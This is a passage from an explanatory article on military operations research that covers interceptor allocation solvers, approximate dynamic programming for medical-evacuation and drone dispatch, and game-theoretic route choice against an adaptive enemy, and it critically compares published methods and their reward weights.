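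Wrong values can do more harm. If A is a decoy, the plan loses 1.8 where the best plan would lose 0.16, because two of the three interceptors went after nothing. A crew that only suspects a decoy can multiply A's value by the chance that it is real. By Liu's rule, an average is enough here. One interceptor should move from A to B when the chance of a decoy reaches just under one half. (This treats decoys as a matter of luck, which they are not if an opponent chooses them to exploit the rule.)

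A third kind of error comes from multiplying the miss probabilities, which is correct only if the misses are independent. Suppose interceptors stop A nine times in ten in half of all attacks, and three times in ten in the other half, when something about the missile confuses their sensors. The average is still 0.6, but two interceptors now both miss with probability 0.25 instead of 0.16, because whatever defeats the first tends to defeat the second. The expected loss rises from 3.4 to 4.3. The allocation is still the best one, but by a smaller margin. An analyst who has tested interceptors only one at a time could not detect this from the results.

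### What it means that the problem is NP-hard

Nearly every paper on interceptor allocation mentions early on that the problem is NP-hard, or that its yes-or-no version is NP-complete. This places it in a large family of problems for which no fast method is known, where "fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying all the groups. Tens of thousands of other problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, are equivalent to this one, so a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which is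 still open.

This applies to the worst cases as problems grow, and a particular attack may still be easy to plan for. There are about 10¹⁵² ways to send 80 interceptors against 80 threats, but a solver with good bounds discards nearly all of them without evaluating them individually.

People often go further and say that the hardest cases must take exponential time, meaning roughly that every few extra interceptors double the work. That claim depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a logic problem in the same family. An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm solves the logic problem in less than exponential time, although its running time still grows faster than any fixed power of the input size. The algorithm will not help an air defence crew, because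 on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory it simply tries every possibility, according to Szeider's calculation in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

### From 80 interceptors to 10,000

When Ahuja and his co-authors began, no exact method could solve a problem with even 20 weapons and 20 targets. They built branch-and-bound solvers, which split a problem into cases and use bounds to rule cases out, and tried several ways of calculating those bounds. Their best solver found a plan for 80 weapons and 80 targets and proved it optimal in 58,477 seconds (about 16 hours) on a desktop computer of the time.

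Problem size did not reliably predict difficulty. With 80 weapons and 160 targets, another of their solvers finished in 0.06 seconds. Its bound is exact for the first weapon assigned to each target and inexact only for later weapons. When there are twice as many targets as weapons, hardly any target gets a second weapon, so the bound is nearly exact. A shortage of interceptors therefore makes the allocation easier to compute.

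Ahuja and his co-authors also wrote a heuristic, a method that looks for a good plan without proving that it is the best. It builds a starting plan and then improves it by swapping targets between weapons, in pairs or in rings of up to eight. One such swap would have repaired the greedy plan for C and D. On the problem that took 16 hours, the heuristic came within 0.0003 per cent of the optimum in 0.16 seconds, so the 16 hours added very little besides the proof. They concluded that the problem was "well-solved" and that even large cases could be solved in real time.

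However, judging the fast calculation requires the slow one. The optimality gap that a solver reports combines the plan's real shortfall with the slack in the bound, and the user cannot tell how much comes from each. With 40 weapons and 10 targets, one of the quick bounds fell 42 per cent below the true minimum. A solver that relied on it would have reported a gap of about that size even if it had already found the optimal plan. A large gap may therefore mean that the plan is bad, or only that the solver has not yet found a bound tight enough to show that the plan is good.

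Later exact methods mostly address the curve in the objective function. One approach, which goes back to Dantzig, the inventor of linear programming, uses logarithms to turn the product of miss chances into a linear sum. This leaves only one curve per threat, which short straight segments can approximate. Branch-and-adjust, a method from 2022, keeps the segments below the curve so that the answer is a valid bound, and corrects the value of each plan it finds. It handled problems with up to 1,500 weapons and 1,000 targets, with optimality gaps of up to 2 per cent within two hours.

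*Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) reformulates the problem to make the objective linear. The solver picks one package of interceptors for each threat instead of deciding where each interceptor goes. It can calculate the expected damage under a package beforehand, so the objective becomes a sum over the chosen packages. 80 interceptors can form more than 10²⁴ packages for a single threat, so the solver starts with a few and adds another only if it would improve the plan.

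To find out whether a package would help, the solver assigns a penalty to each interceptor used, much as the depot's multipliers put a value on fuel and crew time. With a penalty of 2 per interceptor in the small case, the lowest total for A is 5.6, from two interceptors (1.6 in expected damage plus 4 in penalties). The lowest total for B is 3.8, from one interceptor (1.8 plus 2). No plan can therefore bring damage plus penalties below 9.4. Only three interceptors are available, so the penalties are at most 6 and the damage alone is at least 3.4. Assigning two interceptors to A and one to B achieves 3.4, so that plan must be the best, and the solver doesn't need to check the others. On larger problems, this method sometimes selects half of one package and half of another, and the solver has to split the problem into cases again, but far less often than the older methods did.

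Pytlak and colleagues programmed this method themselves and ran it on an ordinary desktop computer with an eight-core processor.

| Method | Weapons × targets | Time | Quality of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver, 2003 | 80 × 80 | 16 hours | Proved best |
| Heuristic, 2003 | 80 × 80 | 0.16 seconds | Within 0.0003% |
| Branch-and-adjust, 2022 | Up to 1,500 × 1,000 | Up to 2 hours | Gap up to 2% |
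| Packages, 2026 test | 80 × 80 | 0.02 seconds | Best or very close |
| Packages, 2026 test | 5,000 × 5,000 | 22 seconds | Best or very close |
| Packages, 2026 test | 7,500 × 5,000 | 19 minutes | Best or very close |
| Packages, 2026 test | 10,000 × 10,000 | 3 minutes | Best or very close |

For 80 weapons and 80 targets, this is around three million times faster than in 2003. Better computers explain only part of that, since a 2019 processor is nowhere near a million times as fast as a 2003 one. The table lists "very close" because Pytlak and colleagues sped up the search with a rounding step that, as they acknowledge, does not guarantee the optimum. The row for 7,500 weapons also shows that difficulty still depends on the ratio of weapons to targets. With 5,000 targets, going from 5,000 to 7,500 weapons made the problem take more than fifty times as long.

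All these times come from invented data. Ahuja and his co-authors drew target values at random between 25 and 100 and kill probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9, because the real figures are classified. This gives every weapon a decent chance against every target, whereas real interceptors have limited range and a radar can guide only so many at once. Each limit adds a constraint, and Pytlak and colleagues find constraints far harder to add to the package method than to a slower alternative built on straight segments. In their tests, the alternative still solved 500 weapons against 1,000 targets in about two seconds. Its plans were usually within a small fraction of a per cent of the best, and about 1 per cent worse in one case. An air defence force might reasonably choose it, since a plan 1 per cent worse than the best matters little compared with an error in the probabilities that doubles the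 expected loss.

### A trained network against a solver

Researchers have tried many other shortcuts, including genetic algorithms, simulated swarms and, in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), a language model. The most striking claim of speed comes from reinforcement learning, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike* (Gaudet, Drozd and Furfaro, 2023). The paper addresses the attacker's version of the problem, where the aim is to destroy as much value as possible. The formula is the same because maximising the value destroyed also minimises the value that survives.

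Their network reads a grid with a row for each weapon and a column for each target, and picks targets for all the weapons at once. During training, a simulator played out each assignment and rewarded the network for the value it destroyed. In 30,000 test runs with up to 20 weapons and 12 targets, the network took 1.48 milliseconds on average, compared with 2,025 for the benchmark solver. Across six variants of the test, the network's median score was 89 to 94 per cent of the benchmark's, while a simple hand-written rule scored 56 to 82 per cent.

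Gaudet and his co-authors describe this as near-optimal performance with a thousandfold speed-up. Both claims depend on the benchmark, a general-purpose open-source solver that does not exploit the problem's structure. It ran out of memory on anything larger than 20 weapons and 12 targets, and in one variant it hung for 24 hours on a single case. Much better methods had been published years before 2023. The heuristic from 2003 found the optimal plan for 20 weapons and 10 targets in less than a millisecond, which is at least as fast as the network. The package method takes about 5 milliseconds on a problem of that size, so the network is only roughly three times as fast.

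The network's speed advantage does not seem to return on larger problems either. A bigger version of the network, for up to 60 weapons and 36 targets, needed 35 milliseconds, while the package method solves 80 weapons and 40 targets in under 30 milliseconds. These comparisons are rough because the computers and test problems differed. In the 2023 simulations, many pairings of weapon and target were impossible, and the sensors sometimes misjudged a target's value. But there is no obvious reason why a specialised solver would do worse than the general-purpose one on the same inputs, and it should be hundreds of times faster. For a static problem, where the crew sees every threat at the start and fires once, a network that loses 6 to 11 per cent of the value now has little benefit.

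Its one remaining practical advantage is that it takes about the same time on every problem. Its slowest run took 28 milliseconds, while the benchmark averaged 2 seconds but once took 72. Exact solvers generally have unpredictable run times, and a crew cannot plan around a program that usually finishes at once but occasionally takes minutes. An easy remedy, though, is to stop the solver when time runs out and use its best plan so far.

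Gaudet and his co-authors suggest another possible advantage of training a network in a simulator, which can include effects that no formula captures, such as a chance of interception that depends on the path a weapon has flown. The network might then beat a solver that has to use a simplified formula. This is plausible, but their experiments do not test it.

### When more missiles may follow

The static formula gives no value to an interceptor kept in its launcher, so a solver will always assign the last one to a target. Pytlak and colleagues write that "no one fires everything they have for economic reasons," but a crew that expects a second salvo has a better reason to hold back. In the small case, the third interceptor prevents 2.4 units of damage. The crew should fire it if keeping it is worth less than that, but the formula provides no way to calculate the value of keeping it.

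Waiting is also valuable because the crew can see what its first shots did. If there is time to fire twice, the crew can send one interceptor to A and one to B, then fire the third at whichever threat is still coming, or at A if both are. The expected loss falls from 3.4 to 2.64 with the same three interceptors, because the crew never wastes the last one on a threat it has already stopped.

In principle, dynamic programming finds the best rule for such a sequence. It works out the best action for every situation the crew could face in the final round, then does the same for each earlier round, back to the present. But each additional threat doubles the number of situations, because it may or may not have survived. Twenty threats give about a million combinations and a hundred give about 10³⁰, before counting which interceptors remain. Pytlak and colleagues found no published results from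 this method for problems as large as 100 targets and 200 weapons.

The case for machine learning is stronger here. *Missile Defense and Interceptor Allocation by Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, Homer and colleagues, 2000) proposed replacing the enormous table of situations with a function, fitted to simulated engagements, that estimates how good a situation is. *Approximate dynamic programming for missile defense interceptor fire control* (Davis, Robbins and Lunday, 2017) used a simpler version of this method to decide how many interceptors to fire at each missile in a salvo when others may follow. Its function is a weighted sum of a few features of the situation, with the weights found by regression. Davis's earlier thesis on the method, *Determination of Fire Control Policies via Approximate Dynamic Programming*, reports an average optimality gap of 7.74 per cent in the main scenario.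 The calculation took a few minutes, compared with 12 hours for exact dynamic programming.

A gap of nearly 8 per cent would be a poor result in the static problem, but the dynamic problem soon becomes impossible to solve exactly. Davis could measure the gap only because the test problem was small enough for an exact solution. Learned rules are needed for problems where nobody can make that comparison. An analyst can still test two rules in a simulator and see which loses less, but cannot tell how far the better one is from optimal.

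Pytlak and colleagues offer a way to use exact solvers instead. Their program plans for all the remaining rounds, carries out only the first, observes which targets survived, and plans again. Control engineers call this a receding horizon. The program needed at most 3 seconds per round for 400 weapons and 400 targets. Pytlak and colleagues also compared it over three rounds with firing all the weapons at once.

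| Weapons | Targets | Surviving value, all fired at once | Surviving value after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 63 | 0 |
| 400 | 400 | 2,458 | 1,269–1,332 |
| 100 | 200 | 4,884 | 4,694–4,762 |
| 20 | 80 | 3,492 | 3,478–3,531 |

When there were as many weapons as targets, the surviving value fell by nearly half. When weapons were scarce, there was little or no gain, because nearly every weapon could already be assigned to a target that had not yet been attacked.

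The gain may come more from checking the results of each round before firing again than from planning ahead. In the three larger tests, the program used about a third of its weapons in each round, so a simple rule that fires a third, checks the results and fires again might have done nearly as well. Pytlak and colleagues did not test such a rule. They give the random arrival of new targets as the reason for studying the dynamic problem, but no new targets appeared after the first round. They acknowledge that the version with real uncertainty about the future remains open.

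They expect learned methods to become useful eventually, but write that these methods take several hours on problems with up to 60 weapons and 60 targets. That figure comes from a paper by Bertsekas and colleagues that is about 25 years old. The running time also matters less than it seems to, because a learned rule does most of its computing in training, long before an attack, and then produces an allocation quickly.

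The two approaches could be combined. Pytlak and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the objective for each weapon used, so that the solver stops assigning weapons when another shot is no longer worth it. They do not say how to set the penalty. A natural choice is a learned estimate of what an interceptor will be worth in later salvos, and an exact solver could then allocate interceptors against the current salvo in well under a second. The solver's proof of optimality would cover the allocation but not the learned penalty, which would be only as good as the simulated salvos used to train it. If it were trained on short raids, the penalty would be too low in a long one, and the launchers would run out of interceptors too soon.

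## Decisions taken one after another: dispatching medical helicopters

Unlike a fired interceptor, a medical helicopter can be used again after an hour or so, but a soldier with a worse wound may need it while it is out. The usual American rule is still to send the closest available helicopter to every call, whatever the patient's condition, according to Jenkins (2019), in *Strategic Location and Dispatch Management of Assets in a Military Medical Evacuation Enterprise*, a dissertation at the Air Force Institute of Technology.

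### When should a helicopter wait?

Suppose one helicopter is free and a routine call comes in. Serving it now is worth 2. With probability 0.3, an urgent call worth 10 will arrive while the helicopter is away, and nobody else can take it. Holding the helicopter back is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, so it should wait. If the probability were below 0.2, holding would be worth less than 2, and the helicopter should go.

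A real dispatcher faces a series of such choices, each of which affects the next. Operations researchers model this as a Markov decision process, which has four parts. The state is everything about the present that matters for the future, such as where each helicopter is and who is waiting. The action is what the dispatcher does. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, and depend only on the current state and the action. The reward is a number that measures what the action achieved.

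The best rule for choosing actions satisfies Bellman's equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of [ *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *V*(*s*′) ]

*V*(*s*) is the value of being in state *s*, *R* is the immediate reward for action *a*, and *P* is the probability that state *s*′ comes next. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, when the dispatcher chooses the action that makes this total largest.

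An analyst can solve the equation for a small problem by dynamic programming, working backward from the last decision. Suppose that γ is 1 and that one call comes in every hour of a shift, urgent with probability 0.3 and routine otherwise. A helicopter that goes out misses the next call, and any call it does not take immediately is lost. The helicopter should always take the last call of the shift, so being free at that point is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. The analyst then uses this value to work out what the helicopter should do one call earlier.

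| Calls left, including this routine one | Value of going | Value of holding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | Go |
| 2 | 2.00 | 4.40 | Hold |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6.08 | Go |
| 4 | 8.08 | 8.80 | Hold |

In the third row, with three calls left, a helicopter that goes out is back in time for the last call and misses only the middle one. A dispatcher who looked just one call ahead would wrongly hold it back.

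### Learning what a free helicopter is worth

The table was easy to fill in because the state was only the number of calls left. *Approximate dynamic programming for the military inventory routing problem* (McKenna, Robbins and colleagues, 2019) studies a problem with far more states, in which cargo drones supply remote outposts. Its medium-sized case has twelve outposts, each with 1 to 12 tons in stock, up to six surviving drones, and a threat that is either high or low. There are therefore 12¹² × 7 × 2 states, or about 125 trillion. A computer that handled a million states a second would need about four years to go through them all once, and exact methods usually need many passes. In Jenkins's helicopter model, the state includes clock times, so the number of states is infinite.

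Researchers call this the curse of dimensionality. *What you should know about approximate dynamic programming* (2009) describes up to three such curses, because states, possible actions and chance outcomes can all multiply.

As in the missile defence studies, approximate dynamic programming replaces the table of values with a fitted formula, here based on features such as how many helicopters are free and how long each patient has waited. The version that both Jenkins and McKenna's group use works in rounds:

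1. Simulate. The program draws thousands of random situations, applies the current rule for one step in each, and records the reward and the situation that follows.
2. Estimate. It adjusts the formula, by regression or by training a neural network, until the value of each situation roughly equals the reward plus the discounted value of what followed.
3. Improve. The new rule picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and estimated future value.
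4. Repeat. The program simulates again with the new rule. It usually blends the new formula with the old one, so that one unlucky batch of simulations does not throw it off.

The formula assigns a value to the situation just after a decision, before the next random event. A dispatcher's program can then compare having the helicopter away with having it at base, without averaging over every call that might come next. Training may take an hour or two.

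The second step is somewhat circular because the program corrects its estimates using other estimates it has made. An early error can therefore spread instead of shrinking.

### The helicopter studies

The main study is *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Military Medical Evacuation Dispatching Policies*, by Jenkins, Robbins and Lunday. It is set in an imagined war in southern Azerbaijan, with helicopters at four bases, two of which have hospitals. In the baseline case, a call comes in every 30 minutes on average, and 70 per cent of calls are urgent, 20 per cent priority and 10 per cent routine. The Army's time limits for these categories are one hour, four hours and 24 hours. The longer a patient takes to reach hospital, the smaller the reward for the flight, because most soldiers who die of wounds bleed to death, and patients who are bleeding heavily need a surgeon.

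Jenkins and co-authors compared a rule learned by a neural network with the closest-available rule. Its score was 24 per cent higher in the baseline case, and urgent patients reached hospital 39 minutes sooner on average. Jenkins's figures also show what happened to everyone else. Out of every 100 calls:

| Category | Calls | Flown, closest-available rule | Flown, learned rule | Hours to hospital, closest-available rule | Hours to hospital, learned rule |
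|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 70 | 46 | 65 | 1.55 | 0.90 |
| Priority | 20 | 13 | 5 | 3.43 | 0.79 |
| Routine | 10 | 6 | 1 | 17.83 | 0.83 |

The learned rule gets 19 more urgent patients onto a helicopter by turning away 77 per cent of priority calls and 89 per cent of routine ones. The patients turned away travel by whatever else is available, without medical care on the way. The times in the table cover only patients who were flown, so the low figure of 0.79 hours for priority patients applies only to the 23 per cent whose calls were accepted.

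The comparison is also uneven because the learned rule lets a dispatcher refuse any call, while the closest-available rule requires the dispatcher to accept every call until five are waiting. Some of the gain must come from being allowed to refuse calls. A simple rule of refusing all but urgent calls when busy might achieve much of the same gain, but the study does not test one.

Jenkins and co-authors repeated the comparison in 30 cases, varying how often calls came, where they came from and how many were urgent. The learned rule was clearly better in 27 of them.

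| Average time between calls | Score of the learned rule against the closest-available rule |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 167 to 347% higher |
| 20 minutes | 86 to 144% higher |
| 30 minutes | 10 to 29% higher |
| 40 minutes | 3 to 59% higher |
| 50 minutes | 26% lower to 2% higher |

When calls are rare, the helicopter is usually back before the next call, so sending the closest one does little harm. Jenkins thinks this simple rule is probably optimal in such cases and expects the learned rule to match it with better tuning. But the results in the table already use the best of 243 training settings for each case, and the learned rule still did 12 to 26 per cent worse in three of them.

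A faster aircraft would help more than a better dispatching rule. With the Bell V-280, which flies nearly twice as fast as the Army's current Black Hawk, the closest-available rule scored 55 per cent above the baseline and the learned rule scored 59 per cent above it.

In a second study, Jenkins let the dispatcher divert a helicopter that was on its way to a less urgent patient, and choose which base each helicopter returned to. The dispatcher could delay calls but not refuse them. With a call every 40 minutes, urgent patients took 56 minutes to reach hospital under the closest-available rule, 53 when that rule also allowed diversions, and 48 under the learned rule. This gain is smaller than in the main study, but priority patients took only about a minute longer than before. Allowing diversions accounted for 2.8 percentage points of the 9.6 per cent improvement in the score, and a dispatcher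 could divert helicopters without software.

### Drones that may not come back

Supplying outposts by drone is a harder version of the problem, because a drone the enemy shoots down is lost for good. In McKenna and colleagues' scenario, each outpost in southern Afghanistan has about 50 soldiers and uses a ton of supplies every six hours. A drone carries two tons. An outpost about to run out gets a road convoy, which the Army wants to avoid. The baseline rule sends drones wherever they will deliver the most in the next six hours, even on dangerous days, and usually all of them are lost by the end of three months.

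In the best result, with nine outposts and eight drones, the learned rule delivered 1,850 tons in three months, compared with 374 tons under the baseline rule. The learned rule's deliveries met 57 per cent of the outposts' needs and cut the number of convoys from 235 to 113. It achieved this by keeping drones at home when the threat was high and never sending them to some of the riskiest outposts.

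McKenna and colleagues made 68 runs with different scenarios and training settings. The learned rule was clearly better than the simple rule in 21 runs and clearly worse in 36. The training settings mattered as much as the scenario. In four runs with the same nine outposts and eight drones, the learned rules delivered 1,850, 1,697, 333 and 296 tons. The last two did worse than the simple rule.

The two good runs blended each round's formula with the previous one and used a form of regression that handles noisy data better. With both changes, the learned rule beat the simple rule in all nine runs with 9 or 12 outposts. It did so in only four of eight runs with 15 outposts, and in an early trial with 27, the simple rule delivered three times as much. Demand at each outpost was also fixed. *Using Approximate Dynamic Programming to Solve the Stochastic Demand Military Inventory Routing Problem*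 (Salgado, 2016) found that a simple weighted sum of features could no longer estimate the values well enough once demand was random and the model included penalties.

From 2011 the US Marines flew three unmanned K-MAX cargo helicopters in Afghanistan. According to McKenna and colleagues, the helicopters flew over 1,700 resupply missions in about two years, and one crashed. In the simulations, a round trip is assumed to fail about 1 time in 100 when the threat is low and about 1 in 5 when it is high. At the Marines' loss rate, there would be little reason to hold drones back, and the learned rule would lose most of its advantage. The assumed rates fit an enemy with much better air defences than the Taliban had.

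### From simulation to an exercise

Rempel and Cai (2021), in *A review of approximate dynamic programming applications within military operations research*, found 18 defence applications meant to support decisions. The deployments they mention are all civilian: scheduling truck drivers, managing locomotives, and stocking expensive spare parts. It seems no one has published a count of how many of the 18 defence applications were put into use, and the helicopter and drone studies above report only simulations.

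*Semi-Markovian Planning to Coordinate Aerial and Maritime Medical Evacuation Platforms* (Al-Husseini, Wray and Kochenderfer, 2024) draws on an exercise in Hawaii in October 2023. It proposes moving patients between islands by having one helicopter lower a patient onto a moving ship and a second helicopter pick the patient up. A program chooses between the ship, an airfield and a direct flight using Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates ten possible futures of ten hours each from the present situation, uses most of the computation on the choices that look promising, and picks the one with the best total score. This method doesn't require learning a rule in advance or having a value formula for every state, but it needs computing time at each decision.

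In simulation, planning with ships scored 35 per cent higher than equally careful planning without them. Without ships, careful planning scored only 10 to 15 per cent higher than a rule that minimised the current transfer time, and it did not beat the rule in every test. Most of the benefit therefore came from the ships, but it depended on one island being much busier than the other. When casualties were evenly divided between the islands, the program never used a ship.

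In the exercise, two Black Hawks moved a manikin by way of an Army ship south of Oahu, with take-off times based on the program's plan. The second helicopter reached the ship three minutes after the first had left. The journey took 76 minutes, including a 16-minute delay caused by other ships in the area, and the program put back the second take-off to match. The exercise tested the timing well, but with only one patient it could not test the harder problem of choosing between patients. Afterwards the handover at sea was recommended for the Army's evacuation manual, which would bring the technique into use but not necessarily the software.

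Work from 2025 has mostly focused on better simulators. Al-Husseini (2025), in *Digital Simulations to Enhance Military Medical Evacuation Decision-Making*, describes one for training planners, who regularly struggle with the trade-off between fetching one patient quickly and keeping the rest of the area covered. *Leveraging High-Fidelity Digital Models and Reinforcement Learning for Mission Engineering* (2025) trains rules for firefighting aircraft in a detailed simulator, but it is a proof of concept and assumes perfect information. The rules in the helicopter studies were learned from simulated calls, so the review *Recent Advances in Disaster Emergency Response Planning* (2025) overstates what those studies did when it credits methods like Jenkins's with learning from real-time data.

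### Whose need comes first

Jenkins's main study weights an urgent patient at 1, a priority patient at 0.1 and a routine patient at 0.01. In the first example above, an urgent call was worth five routine ones, and the helicopter should wait if the chance of missing an urgent call was above 20 per cent. With Jenkins's weights, that threshold falls to 1 per cent for a routine call and 10 per cent for a priority call, if the flights would take equally long. The learned rule therefore turns so many patients away more because of the weights than because of anything found in training the network. Jenkins describes priority wounds as life-threatening too, so a commander might reasonably give a priority patient more than a tenth of an urgent patient's weight. All 30 cases used the same weights, so they do not show how much the results depend on them.

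A refused patient adds nothing to the score, whether a truck gets the patient to hospital in an hour or the patient dies waiting. The categories may also become less accurate, because a medic who learns that nine in ten routine calls are refused has a good reason to report the next routine case as urgent.

The discount factor also contains a judgement, though it looks like a technical setting. Jenkins uses 0.999 per minute in the main study and 0.99 in the second, and describes the discounting as relatively low in both. But 0.99 per minute compounds to 0.55 per hour, so sending a helicopter to a patient an hour from now counts for little more than half as much as sending it now. In the first example, if the urgent call came an hour later, this discounting would reduce the value of holding the helicopter from 3 to 1.6, and it would go to the routine call.

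Al-Husseini and colleagues set the reward for each patient using a survival curve and a straight line, taking whichever is higher. On the curve, a patient delivered to hospital 90 minutes after being stabilised has a 90 per cent chance of survival, and the chance drops to about half at 120 minutes and 3 per cent at 150 minutes. The curve alone would give little reason to fly a patient who would arrive after 150 minutes. The Army also wants its wounded off the battlefield, so the straight line raises that patient's reward to 0.37. This may well be the right policy, but it means that the score doesn't measure only lives saved.

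In the drone study, the reward is the number of tons delivered by air. A ton for an outpost that is nearly out of food counts the same as a ton for one that is nearly fully stocked. *The stochastic dynamic postdisaster inventory allocation problem*, which uses similar methods for civilian relief by truck and drone, counts the harm to people of going without supplies as well as the cost of transport. Under such an objective, the outposts that the learned rule never served would have had higher priority.

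A dispatch model can also treat fairness as a constraint. Jenkins describes a civilian ambulance study by McLay and Mayorga that used four versions of such a constraint to prevent a rule from neglecting thinly populated districts to improve the overall result. A military version might require that helicopters take at least half of all priority calls. The commander would then set a limit that medical staff can understand and dispute, instead of choosing a weight of 0.1 or 0.2.

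### Assumed calls and unexplained rules

Jenkins's simulator generates calls by a Poisson process, in which calls come at a constant average rate and one call does not make another more likely. The justification is that casualties come from many small, scattered, unrelated fights. That fits a counterinsurgency better than the scenario's high-intensity war, where a single attack could produce a dozen calls from the same valley. At an average of one call every 30 minutes, a Poisson process produces four or more calls in the same half hour only about 2 per cent of the time. Training on such calls therefore includes few surges, which are probably what a dispatcher fears most. The model also assumes that helicopters collect patients from fairly safe places and are never lost to enemy fire. Training may even produce a rule that exploits such flaws in the simulator.

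The rule is easier to explain with some formulas than with others. In the best drone run, McKenna and colleagues could read the weights directly. Each surviving drone added about 49 tons to future deliveries, and sending one out under high threat reduced deliveries by 3 to 18 tons, depending on the outpost. A logistics officer could dispute those figures, whereas a neural network's weights can't be read this way. Jenkins tried both kinds of formula on the helicopter problem, and the network performed better in all 30 cases. In the baseline case it improved on the closest-available rule by 24 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for the readable formula.

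Certifying a rule is harder still. In *Approximate dynamic programming for the aeromedical evacuation dispatching problem*, Robbins and colleagues compared learned rules with exact solutions on two small problems. The learned rules reached 99.8 per cent of the optimum with 6 zones and 99.5 per cent with 12. With 34 zones, the researchers could compare the learned rule only with the closest-available rule, which it beat by 12.4 per cent.

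A headquarters that compared the two rules in its own simulator would still need to know the current call rate to choose between them. Jenkins trained a separate rule for each call rate, and Rempel and Cai list the move from high to low intensity as an open problem for all such methods. Suppose calls slow from one every 30 minutes to one every 50, a rate at which the simple rule was sometimes better. Over ten hours the dispatcher should expect 12 calls instead of 20, but the counts vary so much by chance that a dispatcher who used them to judge the rate would be wrong about one time in six.

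## Planning against an opponent who adapts

In the helicopter simulator, casualties occur at random, and moving a helicopter to another base does not change where the next casualty will be. Weather is also unaffected by which roads convoys use. But an enemy looks for those roads, so if planners choose the routes that would have best avoided last month's ambushes, the enemy can learn those routes and wait there next month.

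### A game of two routes

Suppose a convoy can take either of two routes, and the enemy can ambush only one of them. An ambushed convoy loses 10 on route 1 and 20 on route 2, and a convoy that avoids the ambush loses nothing. If every convoy takes route 1, the enemy learns this and each convoy loses 10. Most other simple rules do no better.

| Rule for choosing the route | Average loss once the enemy knows the rule |
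|---|---|
| Always route 2 | 20 |
| Avoid the route of the last ambush | 15 |
| Repeat the cycle 1, 1, 2 | 13.3 |
| Always route 1 | 10 |
| Toss a fair coin | 10 |
| Route 1 at random, two times in three | 6.7 |

If the convoy always avoids the route where it was last ambushed, the enemy can wait on the other route each time, and the losses alternate between 10 and 20. The convoy would lose less if it ignored past attacks. A forecasting model that learns from every new attack can end up doing much the same thing as avoiding the last ambush. If it learns more slowly, the enemy can leave route 2 quiet until the model recommends it, then attack there.

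If the convoy takes route 1 with probability *p*, its expected loss is 10*p* when the enemy waits on route 1 and 20(1 − *p*) when it waits on route 2. An enemy that knows *p* will choose the route with the larger loss. The convoy's best choice is therefore to set *p* to two thirds, where both losses are about 6.7, because any other value makes one of them larger. The enemy can also wait on route 1 two times in three, which makes the convoy lose 6.7 on average on either route, so no rule can guarantee the convoy a smaller loss. This pair of strategies is called a Nash equilibrium.

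Repeating the cycle 1, 1, 2 uses the routes in the right proportions but loses twice as much as choosing at random in those proportions, because the enemy can predict the cycle. Random choice still works if the enemy knows the probabilities, as long as it does not find out which route was drawn that day.

*Exploitability* is the loss a fully informed opponent can inflict beyond the equilibrium loss. It is 3.3 for always taking route 1 and 13.3 for always taking route 2. *StratFormer* (2026) explains that the best reply to one fixed opponent can be highly exploitable if the model of that opponent is wrong. If the enemy waits on route 1 every day, convoys on route 2 lose nothing, while the random rule still loses 6.7 on average. But if the enemy waited on route 1 only to be seen there and then moves to route 2, the next convoy on route 2 loses 20.

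### Robust optimisation

A commander cannot change every decision daily. A bridge takes weeks to build, and the enemy can see where a depot stands. For such choices, a planner may want a single plan that still works under a range of adverse conditions, which is the aim of robust optimisation.

The planner first gives each uncertain number a range. Assuming that every number takes its worst value at once usually produces a very timid plan, so Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a limit in 2003 and 2004. At most Γ of the numbers can go wrong, and the solver looks for the plan that does best when the worst Γ of them do:

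make Σ *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + (the largest sum of any Γ of the terms *d*ᵢ*x*ᵢ) as small as possible

Here *c*ᵢ is the ordinary cost of item *i*, *d*ᵢ is the maximum increase in that cost, and *x*ᵢ is 1 if the plan uses the item and 0 otherwise. *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) describes Γ as an adversary's budget for attacks.

Suppose a convoy has three roads to choose from. The valley road takes 8 hours and crosses two bridges, and damage to either adds 4 hours. The hill road takes 10 hours and has six narrow places, and each one blocked adds 1 hour. The desert track takes 13 hours and nothing can block it.

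| Attacks planned for (Γ) | Valley road, hours | Hill road, hours | Desert track, hours | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 | 13 | Valley |
| 1 | 12 | 11 | 13 | Hill |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 13 | Hill |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 13 | Desert |

A planner who prepares for two attacks takes the hill road and arrives two hours late on every quiet day. One who prepares for four loses five hours a day. The extra computing is modest, because if a fast method exists for the problem without uncertainty, one also exists for the version with a budget on the number of attacks.

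Bertsimas and Sim also proved a guarantee for constraints such as a fuel limit. If *n* uncertain numbers vary independently, and each is as likely to be above its forecast as below it by any given amount, a plan that allows for Γ of them taking their worst values breaks the limit with probability at most e^(−Γ²/2*n*). Allowing for 25 out of 100 keeps the risk below 5 per cent. The guarantee works for breakdowns and bad weather but not for an enemy, who can choose to disrupt whichever numbers do the most damage. Γ then has to come from an estimate of how many attacks the enemy can mount, but most studies assume that Γ and the range of each uncertain number are known.

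### Attacker-defender models

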